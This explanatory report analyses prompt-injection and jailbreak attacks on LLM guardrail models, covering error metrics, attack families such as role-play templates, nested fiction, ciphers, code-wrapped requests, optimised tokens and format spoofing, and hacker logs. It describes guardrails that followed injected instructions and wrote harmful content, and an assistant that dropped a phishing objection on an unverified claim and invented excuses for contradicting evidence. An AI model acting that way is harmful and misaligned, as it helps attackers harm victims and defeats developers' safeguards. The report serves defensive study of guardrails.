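# Prompt injection against LLM guardrails: attack families, injection prefixes and recall under attack

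## What a guardrail model does and how its errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers use LLMs to build chat assistants, search tools and software agents, and train most of these models to refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding ways around that training, so many developers add a guardrail, or guard model, which is a separate model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe before the application passes it on. A developer can change what the guardrail blocks without changing the assistant, and the guardrail can be much smaller than the assistant. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guardrail with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) that returned its verdicts in a median of 14.3 milliseconds.

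A guardrail can fail by passing something harmful or by blocking something harmless. Attackers add text to a harmful request to cause the first kind of failure. Much of the disagreement about guardrails is about how to count the two kinds.

### Where a guardrail sits and what it receives

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, describes the usual pipeline. A guardrail first checks the user's request. If it blocks the request, the application returns a stock refusal and the main model never runs. If it allows the request, the main model writes an answer, which a second guardrail can check in the same way. A developer can install either check or both. The survey also describes guardrails that inspect the main model's internal features while it is writing the answer.

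The input check and the output check can correctly reach different verdicts on the same conversation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under the criminal planning category.

In a software agent, the text under review may also be a web page the agent has retrieved or the output of a tool. A guardrail cannot protect against text it never receives, so Oblakov and colleagues exclude from their claims any instruction in a retrieved document that the application does not pass to the guardrail. They treat an unsafe verdict as a signal, and the surrounding application decides whether to block, refuse or rewrite.

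Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early example of a language model retrained as a classifier, an approach that is now common. Before it, developers could use existing tools for moderating website comments, such as the Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues, who developed Llama Guard, objected that these tools did not distinguish user prompts from assistant responses and that each enforced a fixed policy. They collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them.

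For each check, Llama Guard receives a block of text with four parts. The first is a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each. The second specifies whether to assess the user's messages or the assistant's, the third is the conversation, and the fourth specifies the format for the reply. The model writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

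Some newer guardrails take a policy in the developer's own words. One of them, Shieldstral, has three input fields: an instruction on how strict to be, a yes/no question about safety, and the document to be judged. Kanwat (2026) points out in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that such designs put untrusted text in the same stream as the model's instructions. Llama Guard does the same.

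### From a score to a verdict

A verdict starts as a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a guardrail's score comes from the probabilities of the two verdicts it could give:

score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

The threshold is the score above which the guardrail labels an input unsafe. Oblakov and colleagues choose the verdict with the higher probability, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Other guardrails return only a label, without a score, so developers who use them have no threshold to adjust.

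A detection rate means little without the threshold used to measure it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a small classifier for prompts and reports a test that included 60 harmful requests, each broken into structured pieces. Their mean score was only 0.05, and at the default threshold of 0.25 the classifier flagged none of them. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.03, it flagged all 60, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts.

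### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and two kinds of guardrail

Prompt injection is text in an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions or do an attacker's task instead of the developer's. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would stop translating a passage if the passage contained an instruction to do something else. Willison proposed the name a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Applications at the time joined the developer's instructions and the user's text into one string. Programmers already knew this mistake from SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command.

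Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* states that the company had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI ten days earlier. Preamble had found the flaw on classification tasks, the kind of work a guardrail does.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. An attack that doesn't involve joining the two kinds of text is therefore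 not prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the terms less strictly and allow that a jailbreak can be one kind of prompt injection, or one goal of it.

Some cases are still clearly prompt injections or clearly jailbreaks. An email containing an instruction for an assistant to forward its owner's inbox is a prompt injection, even if it is worded politely. This kind of injection is called indirect because the instruction arrives in outside content rather than from the user. Someone who presents a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel is attempting a jailbreak, and need not override any task that a developer set.

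Content guards, such as Llama Guard and Shieldstral, look for harmful content. Injection detectors, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's prompt-injection models, look for attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. These injection detectors are small even for guardrails. They are among the nine lightweight models in *Overflip* (2026), which range from 22 million to 596 million parameters.

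Recall is the share of the items a guardrail ought to flag that it does flag. Those items are harmful requests for a content guard and injection attempts for an injection detector. The test of injection defences in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used 125 attacks, of which 65 were attempts to extract a secret and 60 were attempts to hijack the model's instructions. A request for help with a crime that made no attempt to override anything would not have belonged in this set. A content guard that missed half of the attacks might still be doing its job, since a request for a password is often harmless as content.

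Some guardrails cover both jobs with a single unsafe label. One of them, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, missed 4 of 4,417 Russian injection attempts, a recall of 0.999. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with their training data, so the recall is somewhat inflated.

### Attacks on the guardrail and attacks on the model behind it

Wang and colleagues state formally that a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail allows the interaction and the main model still produces harmful content. An attack therefore fails if the guardrail flags it or the main model refuses, even if it gets past the other.

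The survey has a separate measure for each event. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through. The attack success rate is the share that get through and draw a harmful response. With one guardrail on the input side, the attack success rate cannot exceed the pass-guardrail rate, and it may be far lower if the main model refuses many of the attempts that get through.

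When the guardrail is itself a language model, an attack on it can be a prompt injection in the full sense: the developer has told the model to classify a text, and the text contains something that alters that task or its outcome. Willison noted in 2022 that a detector built from a prompt could itself fall to the attack it was meant to detect, and Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks". An injection prefix is text that an attacker places before a harmful request so that a guardrail judges the request benign. It is aimed at the guardrail, though it may also affect the main model.

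### The four outcomes

To count a guardrail's errors, evaluators run it on a test set whose items are already labelled harmful or harmless. A harmful item is a true positive (a hit) if the guardrail flags it and a false negative (a miss) if the guardrail passes it. A harmless item is a false positive (a false alarm) if the guardrail flags it and a true negative (a correct pass) if the guardrail passes it.

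The counts below are for HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 6,355 harmful and harmless requests. Oblakov and colleagues had altered the surface form of these requests, for example through transliteration and swapped keyboard layouts. The counts include the totals, the misses and the false alarms. The numbers of harmful requests caught and harmless requests allowed can be found by subtraction.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
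|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2,402 hits | 354 misses | 2,756 |
| Harmless requests | 475 false alarms | 3,124 correct passes | 3,599 |
| Total | 2,877 | 3,478 | 6,355 |

The standard measures are ratios of these cells.

- Recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 2,402 ÷ 2,756 = 0.872
- Miss rate, or false negative rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses) = 354 ÷ 2,756 = 0.128, which is 1 − recall
- Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 2,402 ÷ 2,877 = 0.835
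- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes) = 475 ÷ 3,599 = 0.132
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.853

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the second, so neither depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, as long as the items are of the same kind. Precision uses one cell from each row, so it does depend on that share. When harmful items are rare, a few extra false alarms can lower it sharply. Oblakov and colleagues scored 945 assistant answers, of which only 6.5% were harmful, with two different sets of testing software. The second produced fifteen more false alarms and one more miss than the first. The false positive rate rose from 0.026 to 0.043, and precision fell from 0.689 to 0.568.

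F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. Like precision, it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe inputs, and it doesn't count correct passes. Some authors compute F1 for the unsafe class alone, as above, while others average it with the F1 of the safe class, which usually gives a different number.

The choice of harmless inputs matters as much as the choice of attacks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used an injection test with 125 attacks and 125 harmless inputs, 50 of which were deliberately difficult. One model raised a false alarm on one of the 50 difficult inputs, a rate of 2%. Its false positive rate over all 125 harmless inputs was 0.8%.

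Many test sets contain no harmless inputs. Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guardrails on nineteen groups of benchmarks, seven of which contain only attacks. On an attack-only set, the false positive rate is undefined because there are no harmless inputs to divide by, and precision is 1 for any guardrail that flags anything. Only recall is informative, but a program that labelled every input unsafe would have a recall of 1.

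Two other measures don't depend on a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises a guardrail's precision across all levels of recall. Inan and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.945 for Llama Guard on their own test prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, at 0.847 against 0.856. Each tool did best on data labelled under its own categories. Both measures are useful for comparing the scores of two guardrails, but a deployed guardrail runs at one threshold, and its users encounter only the errors it makes at that threshold.

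### Recall under attack and the bypass rate

Clean recall is measured on unmodified harmful requests, and recall under attack is measured on harmful requests with attack text added. For an input guardrail, recall under attack equals one minus the pass-guardrail rate, provided that both cover the same attempts.

Studies of attacks often report a different figure, the bypass rate, which is the share of initially flagged requests that the guardrail passes once the attack text is added. Kanwat counts this way, and *Overflip* likewise starts from 100 malicious prompts and keeps the 92 that its chosen detector flagged beforehand. This is a sensible way to measure an attack, since requests that would have passed anyway are not evidence that it worked. But it is an incomplete measure of a guardrail because it excludes the requests the guardrail misses even without an attack.

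The two figures are linked, and the link is easiest to see with a count. Shieldstral's clean recall in Kanwat's tests was 47.1%, and the bypass rate for one broad set of attacks was 75.0%. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive. Without an attack the guardrail flags 471 and misses 529. Now add the attack text to all of them. Three quarters of the 471, about 353, slip through, and 118 remain flagged. If the 529 stay missed, recall under attack is 118 out of 1,000, or about 12%. In general:

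recall under attack ≈ clean recall × (1 − bypass rate)

0.471 × (1 − 0.750) = 0.118

The approximation rests on the assumption that requests missed before the attack stay missed. They might not. Attack text can look suspicious in its own right, above all to an injection detector, and so turn some misses into hits. If g is the share of the originally missed requests that the guardrail flags once the attack text is present, the exact relation is:

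recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − bypass rate) + (1 − clean recall) × g

If g is 5%, the result in the example rises from about 12% to about 14%. Some indirect evidence suggests that g is small for Shieldstral. When Kanwat added attack text of this kind to harmless items, the guardrail flagged only 0.2% of them, so the added text rarely triggered a flag by itself. But the text might affect a harmful request that scored just below the threshold differently from a harmless one.

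A second reason the 12% is an estimate is that Kanwat measured clean recall and the bypass rate on different samples. The first included 801 harmful items, and the second consisted of 297 items that the guardrail had already flagged. Multiplying the two assumes that flagged items behave the same way in both samples. Measuring recall on the same harmful requests before and after the attack would avoid this assumption.

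Even when both figures come from the same test set, the guardrail with the lower bypass rate can have the lower recall under attack. Kanwat tested two small content guards, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, on 600 harmful items each, then attacked the items that each had flagged. When the attack was fitted to each guardrail's input format, the bypass rate was 73.6% for ShieldGemma and 81.7% for Qwen3Guard. But ShieldGemma had flagged only 168 of the 600 items before the attack, while Qwen3Guard had flagged 536. By the approximation above, ShieldGemma still catches about 44 of the 600 under attack, or 7%, and Qwen3Guard about 98, or 16%. Qwen3Guard also flagged 27.8% of harmless items in the same tests, against 2.8% for ShieldGemma, and neither the bypass rate nor recall under attack measures these false positives.

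## The main families of attack on guardrails

The same guardrail can keep nearly all of its recall against one kind of added text and lose nearly all of it against another, so a figure for recall under attack means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used.

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 earlier schemes for classifying these attacks, which had 1,488 categories between them. Only 779 of the categories described how an attack text is built, while the rest described other things, such as the channel it arrives through or the attacker's goal. The paper proposes six classes, one for each part of an attack text that can change while the request stays the same: the instruction, the apparent source of the text, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the form of answer requested. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong,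 Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 272 studies, divides the attacks differently, with separate categories for encoding a request, swapping its sensitive words for milder ones, splitting it into innocuous parts, concealing its purpose, and optimising a string of tokens to go with it.

Both schemes describe what an attack does to the main model. A guardrail only has to find the request in a text and judge it under the developer's policy. The seven families below differ in which part of that job they defeat and in whether the main model can still read the request. The second difference matters because an attack that hides the request from both models achieves nothing.

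| Family | What the guardrail fails to do | Can the main model still read the request? | Effect on the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and role-play | Keep to its labelling task, or look past the instructions to the request inside them | Yes | Injection, if the guardrail obeys |
| Claims of permission or authority | Discount a claim that it cannot check | Yes | Misleading context |
| Fictional framing | Recognise that harmful detail stays harmful inside a story | Yes | Misleading context |
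| Disguised wording | Recognise the harmful words or the meaning behind them | Usually, though ciphers depend on the model | Hidden content |
| Requests wrapped in code | Work out what the code would reveal | Only if it can unpack the code | Hidden content |
| Optimised tokens | Give a stable score to a request that is still in plain view | Yes | Disturbed score |
| Imitation of the guardrail's input format | Tell the developer's text from the attacker's | Yes | Injection |

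The last column shows whether each family meets the definition of prompt injection when the target is the guardrail itself. Instructions and imitated formats meet it because they can replace the guardrail's task with one the attacker chooses. Disguised wording and code do not change the task, but they hide the content the guardrail is supposed to judge. Fiction and claims of permission leave the request in plain view, and the guardrail still classifies it, but with misleading information about who is asking or why. Damianakis and Psounis use a broader definition that counts such claims and stories as injection whenever the text overrides an application's instructions.

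Attackers also mix the families. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks using six classes. The median template used two classes, and only 38% used just one.

### Fifteen models on the same 200 prompts

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested fifteen models against most of these families of attack. Thirteen were guardrails: six versions of Llama Guard, four of IBM's Granite Guardian, two of Google's ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge, from academic researchers. The other two were the general-purpose model Mistral-7B-Instruct with two different moderation prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B was the most widely downloaded, accounting for 56% of all guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025.

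The unsafe prompts were the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests, a public suite of blatantly dangerous requests, and 100 safe prompts served as a control. Bassani and Sanchez applied most of the attacks to both sets and reported the miss rate on the unsafe prompts and the false positive rate on the safe ones. Their miss rate covers all the unsafe prompts, including those a guardrail had missed before any attack, so one minus that rate is recall under attack. They called an increase of at least ten percentage points in either rate severe.

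Without an attack, the fifteen models missed 7% of the unsafe prompts on average, and none flagged more than 3% of the safe ones. The table shows miss rates under attack for three of the guardrails and the average over all fifteen. "Best of" means the attacker may pick, for each request, whichever variant gets past the guardrail.

| Attack on the unsafe prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | MD-Judge | Average of 15 |
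|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Jailbreak templates, average of 84 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Jailbreak templates, best of 84 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 61% |
| Nested fiction, best of 5 | 15% | 0% | 70% | 39% |
| Nested fiction, reworded, best of 5 | 68% | 29% | 85% | 82% |
| Typos, best of 5 | 20% | 2% | 47% | 31% |
| Camouflaged keywords, best of 6 | 32% | 2% | 64% | 42% |
| Euphemism | 32% | 7% | 39% | 30% |
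| Ciphers, best of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Code, best of 8 | 87% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| One optimised token | 54% | 32% | 78% | 45% |

The rows are not a ranking of the families, because the attacker gets one attempt per request in some and 84 in others. The optimised tokens also came from a search aimed at the guardrail itself, while people on internet forums had written the jailbreak templates for other models.

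### Instructions and role-play

Language models learn in training to follow instructions. Attacks in this family exploit this by telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions or to play a character who has no rules. A guardrail built from a language model also tends to follow instructions in the text it reads, although its only job is to label that text.

Bassani and Sanchez tested guardrail models with 84 jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts with a slot for any request. Averaged over all the templates, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the templated unsafe prompts. But each of the 100 unsafe prompts got past it with at least one template, so its miss rate is 100% against an attacker who can try all 84. Eight other models also reached 100%.

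The wording of the developer's prompt greatly affected the average miss rate. Mistral missed 55% of the templated unsafe prompts with one moderation prompt and 3% with another, which Bassani and Sanchez borrowed from MD-Judge. Its false positive rate on templated safe prompts was almost the same with both, at 38% and 39%. Under the best-of-84 rule, Mistral still missed every unsafe prompt with either moderation prompt.

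MD-Judge flagged every unsafe prompt placed in a template, even at best choice. But it also flagged 89% of the safe prompts when they were placed in the templates, after flagging none of them in plain form.

| Guardrail | Templated unsafe prompts missed | Templated safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0% | 89% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0% | 85% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 52% |
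| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 30% | 2% |

MD-Judge's verdicts depended mostly on the template and only slightly on the request inside it. Llama Guard 3 8B had lower average recall than MD-Judge but was far better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones when both were in templates.

Bassani and Sanchez could not establish why the false positives were so common. Some of the templates may be harmful in themselves, since a text that demands illegal answers is objectionable whatever request is inserted into it. The guardrails may also have memorised the templates, which are available online. Only the Granite Guardian models and MD-Judge were reported to have included adversarial attacks in their training.

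It is also debatable whether flagging a harmless question inside a jailbreak template is a mistake. An injection detector should flag it, and although a content guard should not, these false alarms may do little harm because few honest users paste such templates into a chat. The bigger concern is that a guardrail that recognises old templates may miss harmful requests in a new one, because it has learned little about the requests themselves.

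A guardrail that misses an attack in this family may have overlooked a short request in a long text, so the miss does not prove that it obeyed an instruction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports clearer evidence of obedience. Young tested ten guardrails from six organisations and found a jailbreak that made two of them, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, write harmful content instead of blocking it. Those two stopped classifying and followed the attacker's instructions, which is prompt injection in the full sense.

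### Claims of permission and fictional framing

Someone who claims to own the server they want to break into gives the model a reason to comply. The request may be legitimate if the claim is true, since companies pay people to attack their own systems. However well a guardrail interprets the request, it cannot verify ownership from the text alone. Giving the claim weight lets attackers exploit it by lying, but ignoring it will block professional security testers.

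Bassani and Sanchez did not test permission claims separately, so they report no miss rate for them. Damianakis and Psounis classify these claims as social engineering, along with appeals to emotion, urgency and obligation, and found at least one such appeal in 29% of the benchmark templates. They distinguish a claim about the real world from scenario framing, which is a request to treat an invented world as the setting.

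Fiction attacks place a request inside a story. Both are readable, so the guardrail has all the information it needs. It fails if it classifies the request as storytelling when the answer would be usable outside the story. A blanket rule against dark subject matter would block novelists who write about crime.

To test this family, Bassani and Sanchez used DeepInception in five settings. This published jailbreak asks for a story with further stories nested inside it. The best-choice miss rate was 15% for Llama Guard 3 8B and between 0% and 2% for the four Granite Guardian models. But three of the Granite models also flagged at least 92% of the *safe* requests in every setting, which suggested that the template was in their training data. Bassani and Sanchez therefore reworded the template but kept its logic. The best-choice miss rate rose from 0% to 98% for Granite Guardian 3 2B and from 15%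 to 68% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

This is a clean experiment because only the wording changed, and it is the study's strongest evidence that a good score can come from familiarity with a particular text. It gives less support to two of the authors' claims. They write that the rewritten template worked better against every model, but Llama Guard 2's best-choice miss rate fell from 90% to 81%. They also suspect that the ShieldGemma models had seen the original template. Those models flagged none of the safe requests placed in it, so if they had seen it, they had not learned to treat the template itself as a sign of danger.

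### Disguised wording

Here the attacker changes the request without adding to it. Bassani and Sanchez call these changes mutations and distinguish them from attacks that add text. The attack works because the guardrail misses the meaning of an altered word that it would have recognised in the ordinary spelling, not because it was diverted from its task or given a false context.

With one typo in each keyword, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the kind of typo, and 20% when the attacker could choose the kind. It missed 32% (the paper's discussion gives 30%) when the attacker could choose among ways of deliberately camouflaging the keywords, such as removing their vowels or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input before it reaches the guardrail may help with typos.

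Euphemism is harder to clean up because every word is spelled correctly, so the guardrail has to infer what an indirect phrase refers to. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the euphemistic versions by hand after finding that automatic methods often changed what a request meant. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of them with one attempt per request. It missed the same share under camouflage, but there the attacker had six methods to choose from, so the euphemism result is stronger.

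None of the four Granite Guardian models missed more than 9% of the unsafe prompts disguised with typos, camouflage or euphemism. But in the control set, all four also flagged at least 92% of safe prompts written with look-alike characters, and one flagged 62% of safe prompts containing a single kind of typo. The models had learned to associate odd spelling with danger. A service used by children, second-language speakers or people typing on a phone would soon run into these false positives. The control set doesn't test euphemism, so the models' low miss rates on euphemistic prompts may reflect a real ability to understand indirect language.

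Ciphers disguise a prompt so that it can't be read without decoding. Bassani and Sanchez tried three well-known substitutions, and when the attacker chose the most effective one, twelve of the fifteen models missed every unsafe prompt. A few models seemed to do well on one of the three. Granite Guardian 3 2B and Llama Guard Defensive caught every unsafe prompt in Morse code, but they also flagged every safe one, so they were responding to the Morse code rather than to unsafe content.

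Bassani and Sanchez conclude that guardrails cannot understand enciphered requests. Their results support this for Morse code and for letters replaced by Unicode numbers, but not entirely for a simple letter-shifting cipher. With that cipher, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 57 of the 100 unsafe prompts and 29 of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 unsafe prompts and 3 safe ones. Both models must have recovered some of the meaning. Several other versions of Llama Guard also flagged unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, but by smaller margins.

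A disguised attack works only if the main model can still understand it. Bassani and Sanchez note that most LLMs can read text altered in these ways, though they did not run the altered prompts through a main model. Typos and euphemisms probably cause little trouble, but it is less certain that the model can read ciphers. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on eleven models and found that a low attack success rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out the transformed request. In such cases, the attack would fail even if the guardrail missed it. The danger is greatest when a small guardrail protects a much more capable model, because the attacker can choose a disguise that only the larger model can read.

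### Requests wrapped in code

CodeChameleon, the published attack that Bassani and Sanchez used for this family, scrambles a request, places it in a programming task, and supplies a function that unscrambles it. Any model that works through the function recovers the request. A guardrail would have to do the same before it could judge the request, but it has to give its verdict immediately. The scrambling hides the request from the guardrail, and the text also instructs the main model to unscramble and answer it.

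When the attacker could choose the best of eight variants, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 87 of the 100 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, which missed 38%, was the only one of the fifteen models to miss fewer than 70.

Four of the eight variants are labelled as code and four as text. On the code variants, Llama Guard Defensive flagged every unsafe prompt and at least 99% of the safe ones. On the text variants, it flagged none of the safe prompts but missed between 39% and 99% of the unsafe ones. Its verdicts therefore depended largely on the wrapper. An evaluator who tested only unsafe prompts in the code variants would have reported perfect recall.

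Llama Guard 3 8B, by contrast, missed 16% of the unsafe prompts on its easiest code variant and flagged no safe ones. Because it still caught most of the unsafe prompts in that wrapper, an attacker would need to find another.

### Optimised tokens

A string of meaningless tokens can change a guardrail's verdict. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a search method that uses a model's internal calculations to find tokens that push its output in a chosen direction. Its inventors used it to make chatbots start complying with harmful requests. Bassani and Sanchez used it against guardrails and placed the tokens after the request, so they were technically suffixes, not injection prefixes.

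With one added token, the fifteen models missed 44.5% of the unsafe prompts on average, compared with 7% when there was no attack. Individual models ranged from 8% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B to 97% for Llama Guard 2. With four tokens, the average was 96%, and the most resistant model, Llama Guard Defensive, missed 81%. The developers of the Granite models had included strings made by the same method in the training data, but one Granite model still missed 41% with one token and all 100 prompts with four.

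The guardrail's failure here is hard to describe in human terms. The request is in plain view, with no disguise, other request or excuse, yet the guardrail's score changes, for reasons covered under the mechanics of injection prefixes. Damianakis and Psounis treat optimisation as a way of finding an attack text and usually class the resulting strings as obfuscation because of their appearance. That works for a catalogue of texts, but a meaningless token does not obscure the request beside it, so this report treats optimisation attacks as a separate family.

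The threat is limited because the attacker needs access to the guardrail's weights to search for the token, and the main model must still comply with the prompt when the token is added. Bassani and Sanchez had access to the weights because they tested downloadable models. Private guardrails are less exposed to the direct version of the attack. The original method used 20 tokens to overcome the training of well-known chatbots, so Bassani and Sanchez think one string that defeats both the guardrail and the main model may be feasible, but they did not look for one.

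### Imitation of the guardrail's input format

When the policy and the untrusted text share one stream, an attacker can copy the markers that separate them, which can leave the guardrail unable to tell which parts came from the developer. This is still prompt injection even if the text doesn't command or persuade, because it changes how the guardrail interprets its task. For each of five guardrails, Kanwat found a variant of this attack that got more than 90% of normally flagged requests past the guardrail while keeping them readable.

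Bassani and Sanchez did not test this family. Damianakis and Psounis, who call it structural spoofing, found it as a named category in only 8 of the 29 classification schemes they compared. Their corpus consists of attacks on main models, where the same trick makes an attacker's text look like a system message or tool output. The trick appeared in 35% of the benchmark templates.

### How far the Joint Research Centre results reach

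Bassani and Sanchez are cautious about their good results. They describe the unsafe half of their test as having only negative predictive power, meaning that it can expose a weakness but a good score does not establish that a guardrail is robust. They used 100 unsafe prompts, all in English and all so blatant that a guardrail would probably do worse on subtler ones. Catching all 100 is also weak statistical evidence, since it is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

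Hardware limited the tests mainly to models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and the tests excluded commercial moderation services. The guardrails date from 2023 and 2024. They were tested on their own, so a miss in the tables doesn't mean that a model gave a harmful answer.

Young tested ten guardrails, including newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on unpublished prompts. All ten guardrails were substantially less accurate on the unpublished prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data, which is plausible, although the unpublished ones may have been harder. The reworded fiction template is better evidence of leakage because the rewrite kept the original's logic.

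### What attackers use in practice

LLMail-Inject, a public competition, shows what people write when they have to get past a defence, whereas test sets contain the attacks that researchers chose to include. Entrants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant protected by classifiers and other defences, and could revise their attempts. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 of the competition's attack templates and compared them with the benchmark templates.

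| Class | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed structure | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |

Entrants used disguise and spoofed structure far more than the benchmarks do, and rarely used fiction. The table shows shares of attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded, so it indicates which attacks people thought worth trying.

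Criminals seem to put less effort into their attacks. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed on computers running AI coding tools. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, describes no sophisticated encoding. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the system under attack, and in many cases the model did not require proof. Other hackers labelled the work as a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws) or a hacking contest. One operator saved a statement in the assistant's long-term memory that all targets were pre-approved, so that it applied to every later session. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (4 August 2026), which reported the findings, adds that the hackers mostly used closed models.

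In one of the logs, a bulk-mail operator wanted to send account notices to millions of people. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and said the plan was close to phishing. The operator replied that the recipients were former users of his site. The model then withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that contradicted his claim. The exchange was in plain language, so it contained no ciphers or optimised tokens for a guardrail trained on them to detect.

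The logs cover AI models and coding agents with whatever safeguards their providers had built in. Talos calls all of these safeguards "guardrails", so its findings cannot show whether a separate guard model was present or what its output would have been. The sample is also limited to people careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them, and the report gives no success rates. One model refused to test a company's systems without the address of a bug-bounty programme or a written scope, and another hacker switched from a model that resisted to an uncensored one.

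The hackers in Talos's logs may have used different methods from the competition entrants because they faced different defenses. The entrants had a reason to disguise their text because classifiers inspected it. The hackers were dealing with assistants whose responses could depend on the reasons given for a request, so they supplied reasons. This is a guess, since the two groups also differed in skill and goals.

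Talos also found hackers splitting a risky job across several sessions and files. One group divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen narrowly defined agents and used neutral verbs in the agents' instructions. Hong and colleagues put this method in its own category, decomposition. It fits none of the seven families because there may be no attack text for a guardrail to find. Each request can be harmless on its own, so a guardrail that judges requests one at a time could label each one correctly and still fail to stop the intrusion.

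## How an injection prefix changes a guardrail's verdict

An attacker can leave a harmful request unchanged, add text beside it, and get a safe verdict. There are three main explanations. The guardrail may obey an instruction in the added text, it may carry out a different task from the one the developer set, or harmless text around the request may lower the request's score. Recent experiments separate these explanations fairly well, but the most detailed ones mostly put the added text after the request, whereas an injection prefix comes before it.

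### Three meanings of "prefix"

"Prefix" has three meanings in the literature, which are easy to confuse because each involves putting one text before another.

| Term | Where the text goes | Which model it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Injection prefix | In the input, before the harmful request | The guardrail |
| Prefix injection | At the start of the answer, because the user's message asks for it | The main model |
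| Prefilled answer | At the start of the answer, because someone other than the model wrote it there | The main model |

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, introduced prefix injection as a jailbreak. The attacker asks the main model to begin its answer with a phrase that sounds like agreement and then respond to the request. Wei and colleagues think the model writes the opening because its training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and then gives the harmful answer because text that starts by agreeing rarely goes on to refuse. GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, so the attack depended partly on the opening's wording.

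If the software interface allows it, a caller can prefill an answer by writing the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The attackers in *Jailbroken* had only a chat window and could not alter the message history, so they had to ask the model to begin its reply with the words they wanted.

Neither method carries over directly to a guardrail. Llama Guard's score comes from the probabilities of the first token it writes, so an agreeable opening cannot come before the verdict. An input guardrail will read a prefix-injection request as part of the user's message and might flag it, but it may never receive a prefilled answer.

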